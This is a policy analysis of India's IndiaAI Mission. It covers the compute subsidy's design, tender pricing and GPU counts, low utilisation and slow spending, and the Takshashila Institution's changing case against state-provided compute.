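# The Takshashila Institution on the IndiaAI Mission: public compute, GPU subsidies and their design

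## The IndiaAI Mission and how its GPU subsidy works

The IndiaAI Mission is the Indian government's main programme for artificial intelligence. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) runs it through a unit named IndiaAI. The Press Information Bureau (PIB), the government's press office, announced the Cabinet's approval on 7 March 2024 in *This approval of over 10,300 crores for the IndiaAI program* (2024). The budget is ₹10,371.92 crore over five years (a crore is 10 million), or about $1.2 billion at ₹87 to the dollar. The largest share goes to compute, the processing power that companies and researchers use to train and run AI models. Most of this power comes from graphics processing units (GPUs) in data centres. Private companies supply the GPUs, and the government pays part of the rent for startups, researchers and public bodies.

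The Takshashila Institution, a public policy research and teaching institute in Bengaluru, has questioned whether the state should provide compute at all since before the IndiaAI Mission was approved. Its work on AI belongs to its High-Tech Geopolitics Programme, which deputy director Pranay Kotasthane chairs. On its research page, *Artificial Intelligence*, the institution says it advocates competitive markets and prioritises open technologies because these build trust, widen access and encourage innovation. Bharath Reddy, an associate fellow, and Arindam Goswami, a staff research analyst, write most of its recent pieces on AI. Nitin Pai, a co-founder of the institution, sometimes writes with Kotasthane and Reddy. They do not all agree about compute.

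### The seven pillars

The government first published the split of the money nine months after the approval. On 4 December 2024, Jitin Prasada, the junior minister at MeitY, told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, that 44% was for compute, 19% for a centre for building Indian models, and 18.7% for startup financing (Agrawal, 2024, *Big chunk of India AI Mission fund to go into AI compute*). On 20 December he gave the upper house, the Rajya Sabha, the amount for every pillar in a written answer, *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024).

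| Pillar | Purpose | ₹ crore | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute Capacity | Access to 10,000 or more GPUs | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation Centre | Indian foundation models | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Startup Financing | Money for AI startups | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| FutureSkills | Fellowships and training labs | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Application Development Initiative | AI tools for health, farming and other public needs | 689.05 | 6.6% |
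| Datasets Platform | Shared data for AI developers | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Safe & Trusted AI | Research on bias, privacy and testing | 20.46 | 0.2% |
| Overheads and contingency | | 102.69 | 1.0% |

Compute gets about 23 times as much as datasets. Its real share of the budget is probably above 44%, because the Innovation Centre also pays for foundation models (large general-purpose models that developers can use to build many applications), and training one takes a lot of GPU time. In January 2025, the ministry called for model proposals and offered compute credits alongside cash grants (MeitY, *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives*, 2025).

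The datasets platform, AIKosh, is a website where startups and researchers can find anonymised datasets and ready-made AI models. It opened in beta in March 2025 and had over 890 datasets that July, according to Storyboard18's *IndiaAI Mission adds over 34,000 GPUs, backs 500+ proposals for foundation models*. By February 2026, PIB counted 7,541 datasets and 273 models from 20 sectors.

The government intends to use the startup financing pillar to support AI companies at every stage, from pre-seed to growth. In December 2024 it was still consulting on how the scheme would work.

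### From tender to bill

In 2024 S. Krishnan, MeitY's most senior civil servant, told an industry summit that companies would create the computing capacity and the government would bear up to half the cost so that selected users could have it cheaply. ELE Times reported that the government might do this through vouchers or through viability gap funding, a grant towards the capital cost of a project that would otherwise be unprofitable. The scheme MeitY set up is closer to a voucher, because it pays part of the user's bill.

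On 16 August 2024, IndiaAI opened a tender inviting cloud and data-centre companies to apply for "empanelment", a place on a list of approved suppliers. The bid document described the invitation as "not a procurement", as Inc42 noted, so a place on the list did not guarantee sales. Nineteen companies bid by the November deadline. MeitY invited 13 of them to present, passed ten on technical grounds and opened their price bids on 22 January 2025.

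Each company quoted an hourly price for each type of chip and each length of contract, from on-demand use to a twelve-month booking. The lowest bid, which officials call L1, sets the price in that category. The company that made it joins the list first, and the others can join only if they match it. E2E Networks, for example, made the lowest bid for a single Nvidia H100 SXM, a chip heavily used for AI training, at ₹170 an hour on demand or ₹130 for a twelve-month booking. A place on the list lasts 36 months and can be extended by 12.

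IndiaAI reopens the list every quarter, and newcomers must bid at or below the existing L1 price, as Prasada explained to the upper house in *Democratization of AI Infrastructure* (2025). This should lower prices as chips age. The price of the H100 SXM did fall, with a lowest on-demand bid of ₹153 in the second round, according to PIB's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025). But not all the published prices fit the rule. The lowest on-demand price for another version of the chip, the H100 NVL, rose from ₹140 in January to ₹168.74 in May.

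Users apply through the IndiaAI Compute Portal, a government website that opened in March 2025. Startups, small firms, researchers, students and government bodies can register if they meet IndiaAI's criteria. Applicants describe their project, prepare a draft bill from the price list and can request a subsidy. A committee decides on subsidy requests. The user then rents the GPUs from a company on the list and pays it whatever the subsidy does not cover.

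Suppose a startup needs 10,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one GPU used for one hour) on H100 SXMs at ₹153 per GPU-hour. The bill is ₹15.3 lakh (one lakh is 100,000). With the full 40% subsidy, the government pays ₹6.12 lakh and the startup pays ₹9.18 lakh.

### Prices before and after the subsidy

Ministers usually quote two GPU prices after the subsidy, an average of about ₹65 an hour and ₹92 an hour for an H100. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister in charge of MeitY, gave both to the Lok Sabha in July 2025, in a reply that Morung Express' *IndiaAI Mission* carried. The H100 figure matches a 40% subsidy on ₹153, which leaves ₹91.80.

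The average price of ₹65 is harder to reconcile with the bids. In March 2025 Prasada put the average L1 price at ₹115 and said the 40% support would reduce it further, which gives ₹69. An average of ₹65 would require an average bid of about ₹108, which is plausible given the cheaper bids of the second round.

The 40% subsidy is a ceiling, so not every user pays these prices. CIO Insider, citing an IndiaAI memorandum of 7 February 2025, reported that only projects of national significance would qualify for the maximum. The Centre for Society and Policy (2026), a research centre at the Indian Institute of Science whose project Amazon Web Services helped to fund, describes a quicker route for small, unsubsidised requests. A researcher who takes it would pay the full ₹153 for an H100 SXM on demand. So ₹65 and ₹92 are best cases, although officials tend to present them as the usual prices.

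By the ministry's figures, most of the saving comes from the tender, before the state pays anything. MeitY put the market price of an H100 SXM at ₹480 an hour in January 2025, so the ₹170 bid was 65% cheaper. It told the Rajya Sabha (2025) on 7 February that the average discount across all chips was 42%.

The market prices in that comparison look doubtful, though. The ministry lists one H100 SXM at ₹480 an hour and a set of eight at ₹11,208, nearly three times as much per chip. The government used a much lower benchmark in March 2025, when PIB's *India's AI Revolution* (2025) put the global cost of GPU power at $2.5 to $3 an hour. That is ₹218 to ₹261 at ₹87 to the dollar, which makes the ₹170 bid 22% to 35% cheaper. The tender still produced low prices, but the size of the discount depends heavily on the benchmark.

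Companies that train foundation models may get a subsidy of more than 40%. The news site Moneycontrol reported that the government pays their whole compute bill and reserves the 40% rate for other work, such as running finished models. Outlook Business repeated this in *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*, but also gave figures that fit poorly with it. Sarvam, the startup with the largest allocation, received 4,096 H100s, and the subsidy covered ₹98.68 crore of its ₹246.71 crore project cost, almost exactly 40%.

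The whole project cost seems to be for compute rather than salaries or data, since ₹246.71 crore would pay for 4,096 H100s for about 180 days at the first round's six-month L1 price of ₹139. The other 60% may come from a different part of the Mission, such as the Innovation Centre, whose grants go to the same startups. That would reconcile the two accounts, but it is a guess. The 100% rate comes from a press report with an unnamed source, while the 40% rate appears in ministers' answers to parliament.

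### How many GPUs

The Cabinet's target was 10,000 GPUs. The government passed it at the first tender, at least on paper.

| Date | GPUs | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 10,000 | Cabinet's target |
| 7 February 2025 | 18,693 | Offers from the first ten companies |
| 21 March 2025 | 14,517 | Offers at L1 prices |
| 30 May 2025 | 34,333 | First and second rounds together |
| July 2025 | 34,381 | Onboarded GPUs from 14 companies |
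| 25 March 2026 | 38,231 | Onboarded GPUs |

The matching rule probably explains the dip in March 2025, because some companies that had offered GPUs at higher prices had not yet agreed to match the lowest bid. By the end of May the first-round total was back up to 18,417, and the second round added 15,916. After that, growth slowed. The latest exact count is 38,231, which Prasada gave to the Lok Sabha (IANS, 2026). In October 2026, *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with Affordable Compute and Startup Support*, on MeitY's Digital India website, still gave the total as "more than 38 thousand". The number of suppliers has also grown little, reaching 15 by August 2026 according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026).

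"Onboarded" means that a company has offered the GPU through the portal, whether or not anyone is using it. For a time, GPUs counted as onboarded even before they were installed. By mid-June 2025, the companies had installed only about 17,300 of the 34,333, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission*.

### Who owns the GPUs, and who pays when they are idle

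The companies that supply the GPUs own them. They are not housed in a single building, although PIB described a "common computing facility" with 18,693 GPUs in March 2025. MeitY told the Rajya Sabha that 14,461 of those GPUs were already running or ready to run on the bidders' own infrastructure in February 2025, a month before the portal opened. More than three quarters of the first-round capacity therefore existed before subsidised use began, though some companies may have bought chips with the tender in mind. Private companies also bought the GPUs added later. In mid-2025 Jio Platforms, one of the suppliers, was buying 752 Nvidia H200s and 268 AMD MI300Xs for the scheme, according to Inc42's *Over 17K GPUs Installed Under IndiaAI Mission*.

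Under the terms of the early rounds, the state pays a share of an approved user's bill. It pays nothing for a GPU that nobody has rented, and the company offering that GPU bears the loss. Long bookings are presumably a partial exception, because a startup that reserves GPUs for six months owes for idle hours too, and the state owes its share. If all 38,231 GPUs ran day and night at the average L1 price with the full 40% subsidy, the state would owe about ₹1,540 crore a year, a third of the compute pillar's five-year budget.

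Demand has been weak. In February, the Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026) described the portal as heavily underutilised. In October, Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) quoted a senior official as saying there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". By then the government had accepted the industry's request to sell the capacity to customers anywhere in the world, at commercial rates above the L1 price.

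It had also changed the terms of the newest tender, for another 10,000 GPUs. A second official told Business Standard that the government would buy five years' worth of GPU time from the winning companies and hand it out to startups, researchers and others as they applied. The state would carry the risk of idle GPUs, because it pays for the hours whether or not anyone applies for them.

The purchase could be very expensive. Ten thousand GPUs running for five years supply 438 million GPU-hours. At the on-demand prices the official mentioned, ₹57 an hour for an Intel Gaudi 2 and ₹168 for an AMD MI300X, buying every hour would cost the government about ₹2,500 crore for the Intel chips or ₹7,360 crore for the AMD ones. The entire compute pillar has ₹4,563 crore. The real commitment could be well below these figures, because five-year contracts should cost less per hour than on-demand use and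 the purchase may not cover every hour. Any fees that users pay would also offset some of the cost. But the new terms would turn a subsidy that rises and falls with demand into a fixed purchase, at a time when government officials say demand is low.

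## Should the state provide compute? The case for it and Takshashila's objections

### The case for the subsidy

Supporters of the subsidy argue first that many startups and researchers cannot pay market rates. At the government's benchmark of $2.50 to $3 per GPU-hour, a university lab would pay ₹10.9 lakh to ₹13 lakh for 5,000 hours. With the full subsidy, the same hours on an H100 would cost about ₹4.6 lakh. Training a foundation model costs a company far more. Running Sarvam's 4,096 H100s for 180 days would cost $44 million to $53 million at the benchmark.

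Ajay Kumar, a former defence secretary and a visiting professor at IIT Kanpur, made a broader case two months after the Cabinet approved the Mission. In *BharatCompute for AI ascendancy* (2024), he argued that the government should offer compute to people who cannot afford market rates, and that the number of new AI startups would show whether this worked. He also worried about control, because three American companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) held about 70% of the world's public cloud market and Chinese companies held much of the rest. Kumar wanted the GPUs to be in India, on an Indian cloud platform, with some in a separate secure facility for classified work. He proposed that Indian vendors supply a pool of 10,000 GPUs and that the government underwrite it, and he hoped this would prompt industry to build much more.

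MeitY's scheme follows this plan fairly closely. S. Krishnan of MeitY defended it at the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, saying the government wanted private companies to invest in data centres, so it subsidised access to compute and left them to build the centres. "In effect, we have underwritten the market," he said, according to Outlook Business' *India to Drive Private Investment in AI Infra by Subsidising Compute*. Krishnan put the Indian price at about $0.65 per GPU-hour, roughly a quarter of the price abroad. This comparison favours the scheme because the Indian figure is a subsidised average that includes cheaper chips, while the foreign price is unsubsidised.

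Ministers also wanted more than cheap computing. In late 2023 Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior minister at MeitY, was quoted by the AI Now Institute as saying that India could settle for an AI ecosystem driven by Google, Meta and Indian companies, but "we certainly don't think that is enough". He wanted "sovereign AI", which means AI capability that a country can keep using if foreign suppliers or governments withdraw access. A market supplied mostly by foreign companies does not meet that goal, even if compute is plentiful.

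### How Takshashila's argument developed

Takshashila published its first long paper on the subject in November 2023, four months before the Cabinet approved the Mission. In the June revision, *A Pathway to AI Governance*, Reddy, Pai and colleagues (2024) divide AI into data, compute, models and applications, and ask whether companies can compete at each stage. They treat compute mainly as a problem of competition in cloud services. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent computing power to Indian developers and also sell models and applications that compete with those developers' products. A cloud company could use this position to impose restrictive contracts, or charge so much for moving data out that customers cannot afford to leave. The paper's main remedies are light regulation and lower barriers for new cloud companies.

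The same paper recommended that India create "sovereign computing resources" for the military and government that would also serve industry and academia. Takshashila therefore supported some public provision, but the paper questioned whether a public supercomputer would work well. It forecast that H100s would be scarce until mid-2024 and warned that competitors might have faster chips by the time a government obtained them. It also noted that nobody had a reliable measure of India's existing compute or a forecast of demand. For models aimed at specific Indian problems, it argued that "a more targeted and modest domestic compute capacity" would be enough.

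Reddy was more critical in a Moneycontrol column, *GoI’s Rs 10,000 crore plan*. He wrote that the plan was not the best use of public funds and that the government should spend on things the private sector does not usually provide.

In February 2024, an anonymous blog posted what appears to be a reworded copy of the whole column, *It is necessary to reevaluate the Indian government's Rs 10,000 crore proposal* (2024), so details may differ from what Reddy wrote. According to the copy, no market failure justifies a state-run facility. New Nvidia GPUs took up to 52 weeks to arrive and would soon be out of date. Running them would take specialist knowledge and constant investment, and officials would allocate them less efficiently than prices would. The copy makes an exception for some military and national security uses.

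Most of these objections apply to a facility that the government buys and runs. MeitY avoided them by leaving the GPUs with private companies, which offered more than the Cabinet's target within a year. The objection about allocation still holds, because a committee decides who gets the subsidy. The objection about ageing chips may apply again under the newest tender, with its five-year purchase.

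In *Building the Yard*, an essay of 26 February 2024 for the University of Pennsylvania's Center for the Advanced Study of India, Reddy cited estimates that India had 16% of the world's AI workforce but that more than 80% of its best AI researchers moved abroad. He expected Indian companies to struggle to build world-class models and to do better at applications, which depend more on engineering. If he is right, cheap GPUs would remove only one obstacle to an Indian foundation model. Reddy also called Nvidia's share of the GPU market, over 90%, a geopolitical risk.

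The Takshashila Institution's emphasis changed in early 2025. *Pathways to AI Sovereignty for India*, a blog post published shortly after that February's Paris AI summit, defines sovereignty as the ability to act independently and serve the country's people, even when other countries are hostile. Sovereignty in this sense does not require self-sufficiency. The post accepts that India needs basic capability in compute, data, models and applications as "an essential shield" in case it loses all access to foreign AI. It then discusses how much of this the state should lead.

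It answers that the Mission is "spread too thin" across seven pillars for a state with limited capacity to carry out programmes, and that the government should concentrate on a few of them, such as a shared data platform for private companies. This criticism is about priorities and concedes a good deal to the government. It is also slightly odd, since the programme gives 63% of its money to two pillars. Reddy later came closer to the opposite criticism, finding that compute subsidies take over 40% of the budget while the other pillars seem to get little attention (Sahdev 2026, *Why India’s AI mission is funding the wrong half*).

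By 2026 Takshashila was mostly arguing about how to run the subsidy. In a February post, it criticised the portal's approval process and proposed a different way to deliver support. An April post on its *The Case for Open Compute Architecture* (2026) called the subsidy's intent "sound" but objected to spending the money on proprietary chips. Neither post repeats Reddy's argument that the state should leave compute to the market.

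That argument still deserves a test, because the government is about to spend more. It depends on four premises:

1. Private companies would supply the compute anyway.
2. No market failure justifies public money.
3. Public support distorts or displaces private investment.
4. The risk of losing foreign access does not justify paying for imported GPUs in India.

### Would private companies supply the compute anyway?

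Private companies can mostly supply the compute India needs. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that global cloud companies were meeting India's demand at the time, although challenges remained. Most of the GPUs in the Mission's first round also existed before the portal opened. Investment has since grown enormously. In *Hyperscaler Heaven* (October 2026), the Rhodium Group counted over $300 billion of commitments to Indian AI data centres in the previous year and expected operating capacity to at least triple within three years. The compute pillar's entire five-year budget is about $525 million, less than 0.2% of those commitments.

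India's central government supports the data-centre boom with a 20-year tax holiday, and state governments add concessions on land, power and duties. The boom suggests that companies would build data centres without a subsidy on users' GPU bills, but it does not show what they would do with no state support.

New data centres in India will not necessarily help Indian startups, though. Rhodium expects them to serve mainly overseas customers because domestic demand is so low. That is a problem for both sides of the argument. If Indian users leave GPUs idle even at subsidised rates, a shortage of supply is probably not holding them back, and adding more subsidised GPUs will not help them.

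Sahdev argues that compute would get cheaper without Indian money. The cost of reaching a given level of AI capability falls every year, so a subsidy mostly buys "a few years of speed". This is a good argument against subsidising routine uses, which can wait. It is weaker for a company trying to match the best foreign models, because those models keep improving. Rental prices may not fall steadily either, because Rhodium reports that American demand for compute exceeds American capacity, and Indian suppliers can sell to those customers.

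### Is there a market failure?

A market failure occurs when a market left alone produces too much or too little of something for society's good. GPUs are expensive partly because they are scarce and costly to make, so a high price alone does not establish a market failure. A startup that cannot afford them may have a business that does not justify the cost. Kumar would therefore also have to explain why society loses when users who cannot afford GPUs go without them.

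Market power could be one reason for the state to provide compute. Takshashila has worried about it since its first paper, but Reddy did not consider the three big cloud companies' combined share, 65% by his figure, a concern in itself. He worried that they might use it to weaken competition in models and applications. Their rivalry helps developers in the short run because they offer AI companies large discounts in the hope of keeping them as customers. The harm comes later, if a developer has built everything on one cloud and finds it too expensive to leave. A regulator can act directly against exit fees and restrictive contracts. A GPU subsidy may help competition a little by sending some customers to Indian suppliers, but it does not change those contracts.

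Research is a better reason for the state to subsidise compute. A lab that publishes a model or dataset helps many people who never pay for it, so a lab that has to cover the full cost will do less of this work than society would want. Figures in Reddy's essay support this, although he did not use them to defend the subsidy. In 2022 companies produced 32 significant machine-learning models and universities produced three. Universities have less money for compute and are more likely to publish what they make.

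Takshashila uses similar reasoning when it asks the government to pay for open datasets. But MeitY's subsidy is not aimed at work of this kind. Takshashila noted in February 2026 that users do not have to share the models or datasets they produce.

Raising a rupee in taxes also costs society more than a rupee, because taxes discourage some useful work and investment. Economists call this the marginal cost of public funds, and the reworded copy of Reddy's column puts it at ₹3 for each rupee of government spending. At that rate, the compute pillar would have to produce benefits of about ₹13,700 crore to be worthwhile. A startup that would have rented the same GPUs without help gains only the rupee it saves, so the other ₹2 would have to come from projects that would not otherwise have happened, or from benefits to other people.

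The copy gives no source for the ₹3 figure, and a lower figure would make the subsidy much easier to defend. The same test applies to the datasets that Reddy would prefer to fund. It favours data over compute only if data produces more benefit per rupee, which is plausible for data that anyone can reuse but still needs evidence.

### Does the subsidy displace private investment?

Governments can crowd out private investment by selling what companies were about to sell. Krishnan says the Mission encourages private investment instead, and the design of the early rounds supports him. The subsidy brings customers to private suppliers, and at least one of them, Jio, bought GPUs for the scheme. Companies outside the list will probably lose out, because they compete against prices that the state has cut by up to 40%.

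Neither effect can be very large while so much capacity is idle. Business Standard reported in October 2026 that the suppliers were seeking customers abroad, which they would have little reason to do if subsidised users were filling their GPUs.

Krishnan's claim to have "underwritten the market" is weaker. An underwriter takes the loss when buyers do not appear, and the state would do that only under the newest tender. That tender also makes displacement a real danger, because a government that has bought five years of GPU time will want people to use it and will have good reason to offer it at prices companies cannot match. Takshashila's case against provision is stronger against this tender than against the scheme Krishnan described.

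A 2026 opinion piece in Rising Kashmir raises a separate worry about India's own chip industry. It argues that by paying the full cost of training foundation models, the state guarantees demand for Nvidia while the government's project to design an Indian GPU is still at an early stage. Production was projected for 2029. The subsidy could make it harder for the Indian chip to win customers then, because developers will have spent years writing software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform.

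### Would GPUs in India help if foreign access stopped?

In *Build, Not Buy* (2026), Konark Bhandari, a fellow at the think tank Carnegie India, gives a recent example of how India could lose access to AI chips. In January 2025, the Biden administration limited how many AI chips companies in most countries could import. The rule exempted eighteen countries, but not India. The US government later withdrew the rule, though its Government Accountability Office has since decided that the withdrawal must go to Congress before it can formally take effect.

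Access to models is uncertain too. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model, which is unusually good at hacking, to about forty organisations, none of them Indian. The US government later ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to another model, Fable 5.

GPUs in India would help in some of these cases. Installed chips keep working after exports stop, so a domestic stock would give India time, perhaps several years. If a foreign company cut off its service, Indian companies could also use the GPUs to run open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. According to Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan's *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?* (November 2026), Sarvam already plans to offer such models, including several from China. But GPUs would not give India access to Mythos or Fable, and India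 would still need foreign suppliers to replace the chips.

The Takshashila Institution argued in April 2026 that every rupee spent on access to proprietary GPUs deepens India's dependence on American companies and American export law. This argument is persuasive for the next generation of chips, but Takshashila overlooks that most startups would otherwise rent the same Nvidia GPUs from an American cloud company. They would then depend on Nvidia, the cloud company and US law. Renting from an Indian supplier removes only the dependence on the American cloud company.

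The Mission is still a poor way to build an emergency reserve. Private companies own the GPUs and are preparing to sell time on them worldwide, so the state would need a contractual or legal right to take capacity back in a crisis. Foreign sales could also give Washington a new reason to limit chip exports to India if many of the customers were Chinese. Rhodium expects Chinese AI developers, who are short of compute, to be keen to rent spare capacity in India while American export rules leave room for remote use.

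The two sides nearly agree on military and classified work. Kumar wants a secure facility, Reddy and colleagues accept a need for sovereign compute, and even the reworded column makes an exception for such work. A portal that rents GPUs to startups and students does not meet that need.

Bhandari, by contrast, thinks the state has been too modest, because it has bought access to compute without learning to make any of it. He compares a cheap access scheme built on imported GPUs to a subsidised bus service on an expensive toll road. He would rather India made something that other countries' AI industries cannot do without, so that cutting India off would hurt them as well.

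Bhandari's model is ASML, a Dutch company that trailed Nikon and Canon in chipmaking equipment in the 1990s and is now the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. For India he suggests advanced packaging, which joins several chips closely together so that data moves between them faster. The interposer, which connects the chips, can be made with older manufacturing technology that India could readily set up. He also says US export controls mostly cover other parts of the industry.

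Like Bhandari, the Takshashila Institution recommends in *Pathways* that India become good enough at one part of the AI supply chain that other countries would hesitate to act against it. Takshashila points to software, services and open-source AI, where India already has skilled people. But Bhandari warns against assuming that India belongs in applications, and wants the state to take on hard manufacturing problems as it has with semiconductors.

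Making chips in India would not by itself secure the country's supply. IMPRI's *Beyond the Data Centre Boom* points out that a foreign government could order the owner of a chip's design, or of the equipment that makes it, to stop a factory in India from supplying Indian customers. Packaging has the same weakness if a foreign company owns the technology. India would gain leverage only if it owned something that others needed, which would take a long time to develop. ASML set up its research consortium for extreme ultraviolet lithography machines in 1998, and chipmakers did not use the machines for mass production until about two decades later.

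## How the money and the GPUs have been used

### The budget

The government has spent much less on the Mission than it planned. Bharath Reddy and his colleague Sridhar Krishna give the figures in *India AI Mission*, an analysis written after the February 2026 budget for Takshashila's newsletter, Technopolitik. The government spent ₹19.24 crore in 2024-25 (India's financial year runs from April to March). It budgeted ₹2,000 crore for 2025-26 and later cut that to ₹800 crore. For 2026-27 it budgeted ₹1,000 crore.

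Those three years add up to ₹1,819 crore, or 17.5% of the five-year outlay. To spend the rest on time, the government would need about ₹4,280 crore in each of the final two years, more than four times the 2026-27 budget.

Even 17.5% is too high, because it counts the ₹800 crore as spent. *Demands for Grants (2026-27)* (2026), by Parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, gives actual spending up to the end of December 2025.

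| Year | First budget (₹ crore) | Revised budget (₹ crore) | Spent (₹ crore) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024-25 | 551.75 | 173 | 19.24 |
| 2025-26 | 2,000 | 800 | 256.86 by 31 December 2025 |
| 2026-27 | 1,000 | | |

To use the full ₹800 crore, the Mission would have had to spend ₹543 crore in three months, twice what it spent in the previous nine. MeitY told the committee that the early work had been setting up institutions, consulting and writing guidelines, and that activity had sped up in recent months. It again asked for ₹2,000 crore for 2026-27 and got ₹1,000 crore.

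People in the industry disagreed about what the new budget meant. In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When India's AI Ambitions Met Fiscal Reality*, Ankush Sabharwal, who runs the AI company CoRover, said ₹1,000 crore was a 25% increase on the ₹800 crore actually spent. His comparison has the same flaw as the 17.5% figure, because ₹800 crore was a revised estimate, not actual spending. Rohit Kumar of the consulting firm The Quantum Hub thought the programme had lost momentum, since there had been talk of expanding it to ₹20,000 crore.

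Slow spending is common among MeitY's newer schemes, so it is weak evidence against compute subsidies. Menon (2026), in *Demand for Grants 2026-27 Analysis*, found that the ministry used only 9% of its semiconductor budget in 2024-25. Takshashila's tables show something similar at the science ministry, where the government budgeted ₹20,000 crore in 2025-26 for a fund that supports private research and development, then cut the allocation to ₹3,000 crore.

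Reddy and Krishna like that fund and the National Research Foundation because both address what they consider a more basic problem, the weakness of research in Indian universities and companies. They also think the government cares more about AI diffusion (the spread of AI into everyday use by firms, government and individuals) than about competing with the best American and Chinese models. All 11 mentions of AI in the budget speech were about uses such as farming, education and public services. They say even the Indian models the Mission funds are meant mainly to let people use public services in their own languages.

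### Who got the subsidy

The same analysis reports that over 85% of the more than ₹1,100 crore in subsidies disbursed under the compute pillar went to Indian generative AI models. It names Sarvam, BharatGen, Soket AI, Gnani.ai, Gan.ai, Avataar AI and Zenteq as recipients. It interprets the subsidy as a way to create demand for Indian data centres and to make compute cheaper for uses the government considers a priority, which for now are mostly Indian models. It argues that the tax cuts for data centres in the same budget will probably do much more to create that demand.

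The government cannot have paid out ₹1,100 crore by then. All seven pillars of the Mission together had spent ₹276 crore by the end of 2025. According to veda.ng, a blog that cites a ministerial reply to the Rajya Sabha, IndiaAI had received ₹400.94 crore by 9 February 2026. Earlier, when the portal listed some 34,000 GPUs, Outlook Business reported that about ₹112 crore of GPU subsidy had been disbursed.

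The ₹1,100 crore is therefore almost certainly subsidy that the government had approved and would pay as users ran up bills. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan cite a later analysis by the news site ThePrint of 304 approvals on the portal up to 8 October 2026, which found ₹1,275 crore of subsidy, accurately described as "committed".

| Recipients | Committed subsidy (₹ crore) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation-model builders | 1,058 | 83% |
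| Government departments and state-owned companies | about 159 | 12.5% |
| Researchers, students and fellows | 10 | 0.8% |
| Everyone else | about 47 | 3.7% |

Takshashila was right about who benefits, even though it mistook approvals for payments. The model builders' ₹1,058 crore came from 16 approvals, an average of ₹66 crore each, while some researchers got a subsidy of ₹18. Total commitments have also grown slowly, rising by less than ₹175 crore in the eight months after Takshashila's analysis.

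Whether this concentration is a mistake depends on what the subsidy is for. In *India's AI compute race*, Singh (2026) asked people in the industry how India should share out its GPUs. Hari Balaji, a partner at the consultancy EY India, wanted them to go to "a few deserving players" because scale matters so much in training the best models. Omprakash Subbarao, who runs the research and development arm of the Indian Institute of Science, would start by giving researchers in language technology and safety a basic allocation with very little paperwork. The economic case for a subsidy is strongest for researchers, who have received less than 1% of the money. The same case applies to model builders only if they release their models openly.

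### How many GPUs are in use

In February 2026, the Takshashila Institution counted 15,114 of about 40,000 GPUs in use (38%) and just over 300 users. Press reports soon gave much lower figures. In March, telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) put use at a fifth of the GPUs. The Ken's *India has two sovereign-AI programmes. One is official, the other isn't* reported that more than three-quarters were unused. Both appear to rely on the same Economic Times story about a letter from IndiaAI to its suppliers, so neither confirms the other.

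According to Economic Times figures quoted by veda.ng, suppliers had committed 33,099 GPUs. IndiaAI had assigned 12,638 of them (38%) to users, who were using 7,418 (22% of the total). Takshashila's 38% matches the assigned share, so the 15,114 GPUs it described as "in use" were probably only assigned. If so, the underuse it criticised was worse than it reported.

The figure of "just over 300" users probably comes from adding up the user categories in the Rajya Sabha reply, which total 305, but some users may appear in more than one category. In March, Prasada told the Lok Sabha that 190 projects had been approved. Government bodies had 78 of them and startups and small firms had 46, according to *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026).

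By August the number of projects had risen to 237, and the government had sanctioned 93.18 lakh (9.3 million) GPU-hours for them, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*. If 38,000 GPUs ran continuously for a year, they would supply about 333 million GPU-hours. The sanctioned hours are 2.8% of that, enough to run fewer than 1,100 GPUs continuously for a year.

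The GPU-hour total for all 237 projects must leave out most or all of Sarvam's allocation, and it probably leaves out the other foundation models as well. Sarvam's 4,096 H100s alone would use about 179 lakh GPU-hours in six months, nearly twice that total. The total is therefore too incomplete to show that usage across the whole mission was very poor.

It may be missing more than that. ThePrint's count implies about ₹217 crore of subsidy for users other than model builders. If the state pays at most 40% of their bills, those bills total at least ₹542 crore, enough for roughly 470 lakh GPU-hours at the average price of ₹115. Some users may have chosen expensive chips, and the government approved more projects between August and October, but neither seems likely to explain a fivefold gap. The 2.8% is best read as a sign of how little compute small users have been granted, and the 22% is the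 better estimate of overall use.

### Why so many GPUs are idle

According to IndiaAI's letter, about 20,500 of the committed GPUs had not been assigned to anyone, and another 5,200 had been assigned to users who were not using them.

Slow approvals could explain much of the first gap. The Takshashila Institution suggested in February that low use "may simply be a result of bureaucratic hurdles", and telecomlive also blames slow allocation. But slow approvals cannot explain the second gap, because those users had already been approved. Most of them still had to pay at least 60% of the bill, and telecomlive lists users' finances among the causes.

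It also blames suppliers for deploying the chips slowly. This was a problem in 2025, when officials told Outlook Business that there was a short-term "supply crunch" because only about half the GPUs were installed. Slow deployment is a poor explanation for October 2026, when suppliers had so much spare capacity that they wanted to sell it abroad.

The Rhodium Group thinks the main problem is weak demand in India. The suppliers' request to sell abroad is better evidence of this than the idle GPUs on the portal, which a slow committee would also leave idle. Companies that pay commercial rates don't need the subsidy committee's approval, so if many Indian companies wanted GPUs at those rates, suppliers would have less need to look overseas. Foreign customers may pay more, but the official who explained the decision to Business Standard said it was meant to keep suppliers profitable until Indian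 demand picked up.

There is similar evidence from one supplier. The Ken reports that GPU utilisation at E2E Networks, a listed cloud company, has fallen sharply in recent quarters. E2E is on the Mission's list of suppliers, so some of that fall may come from the GPUs it set aside for the portal.

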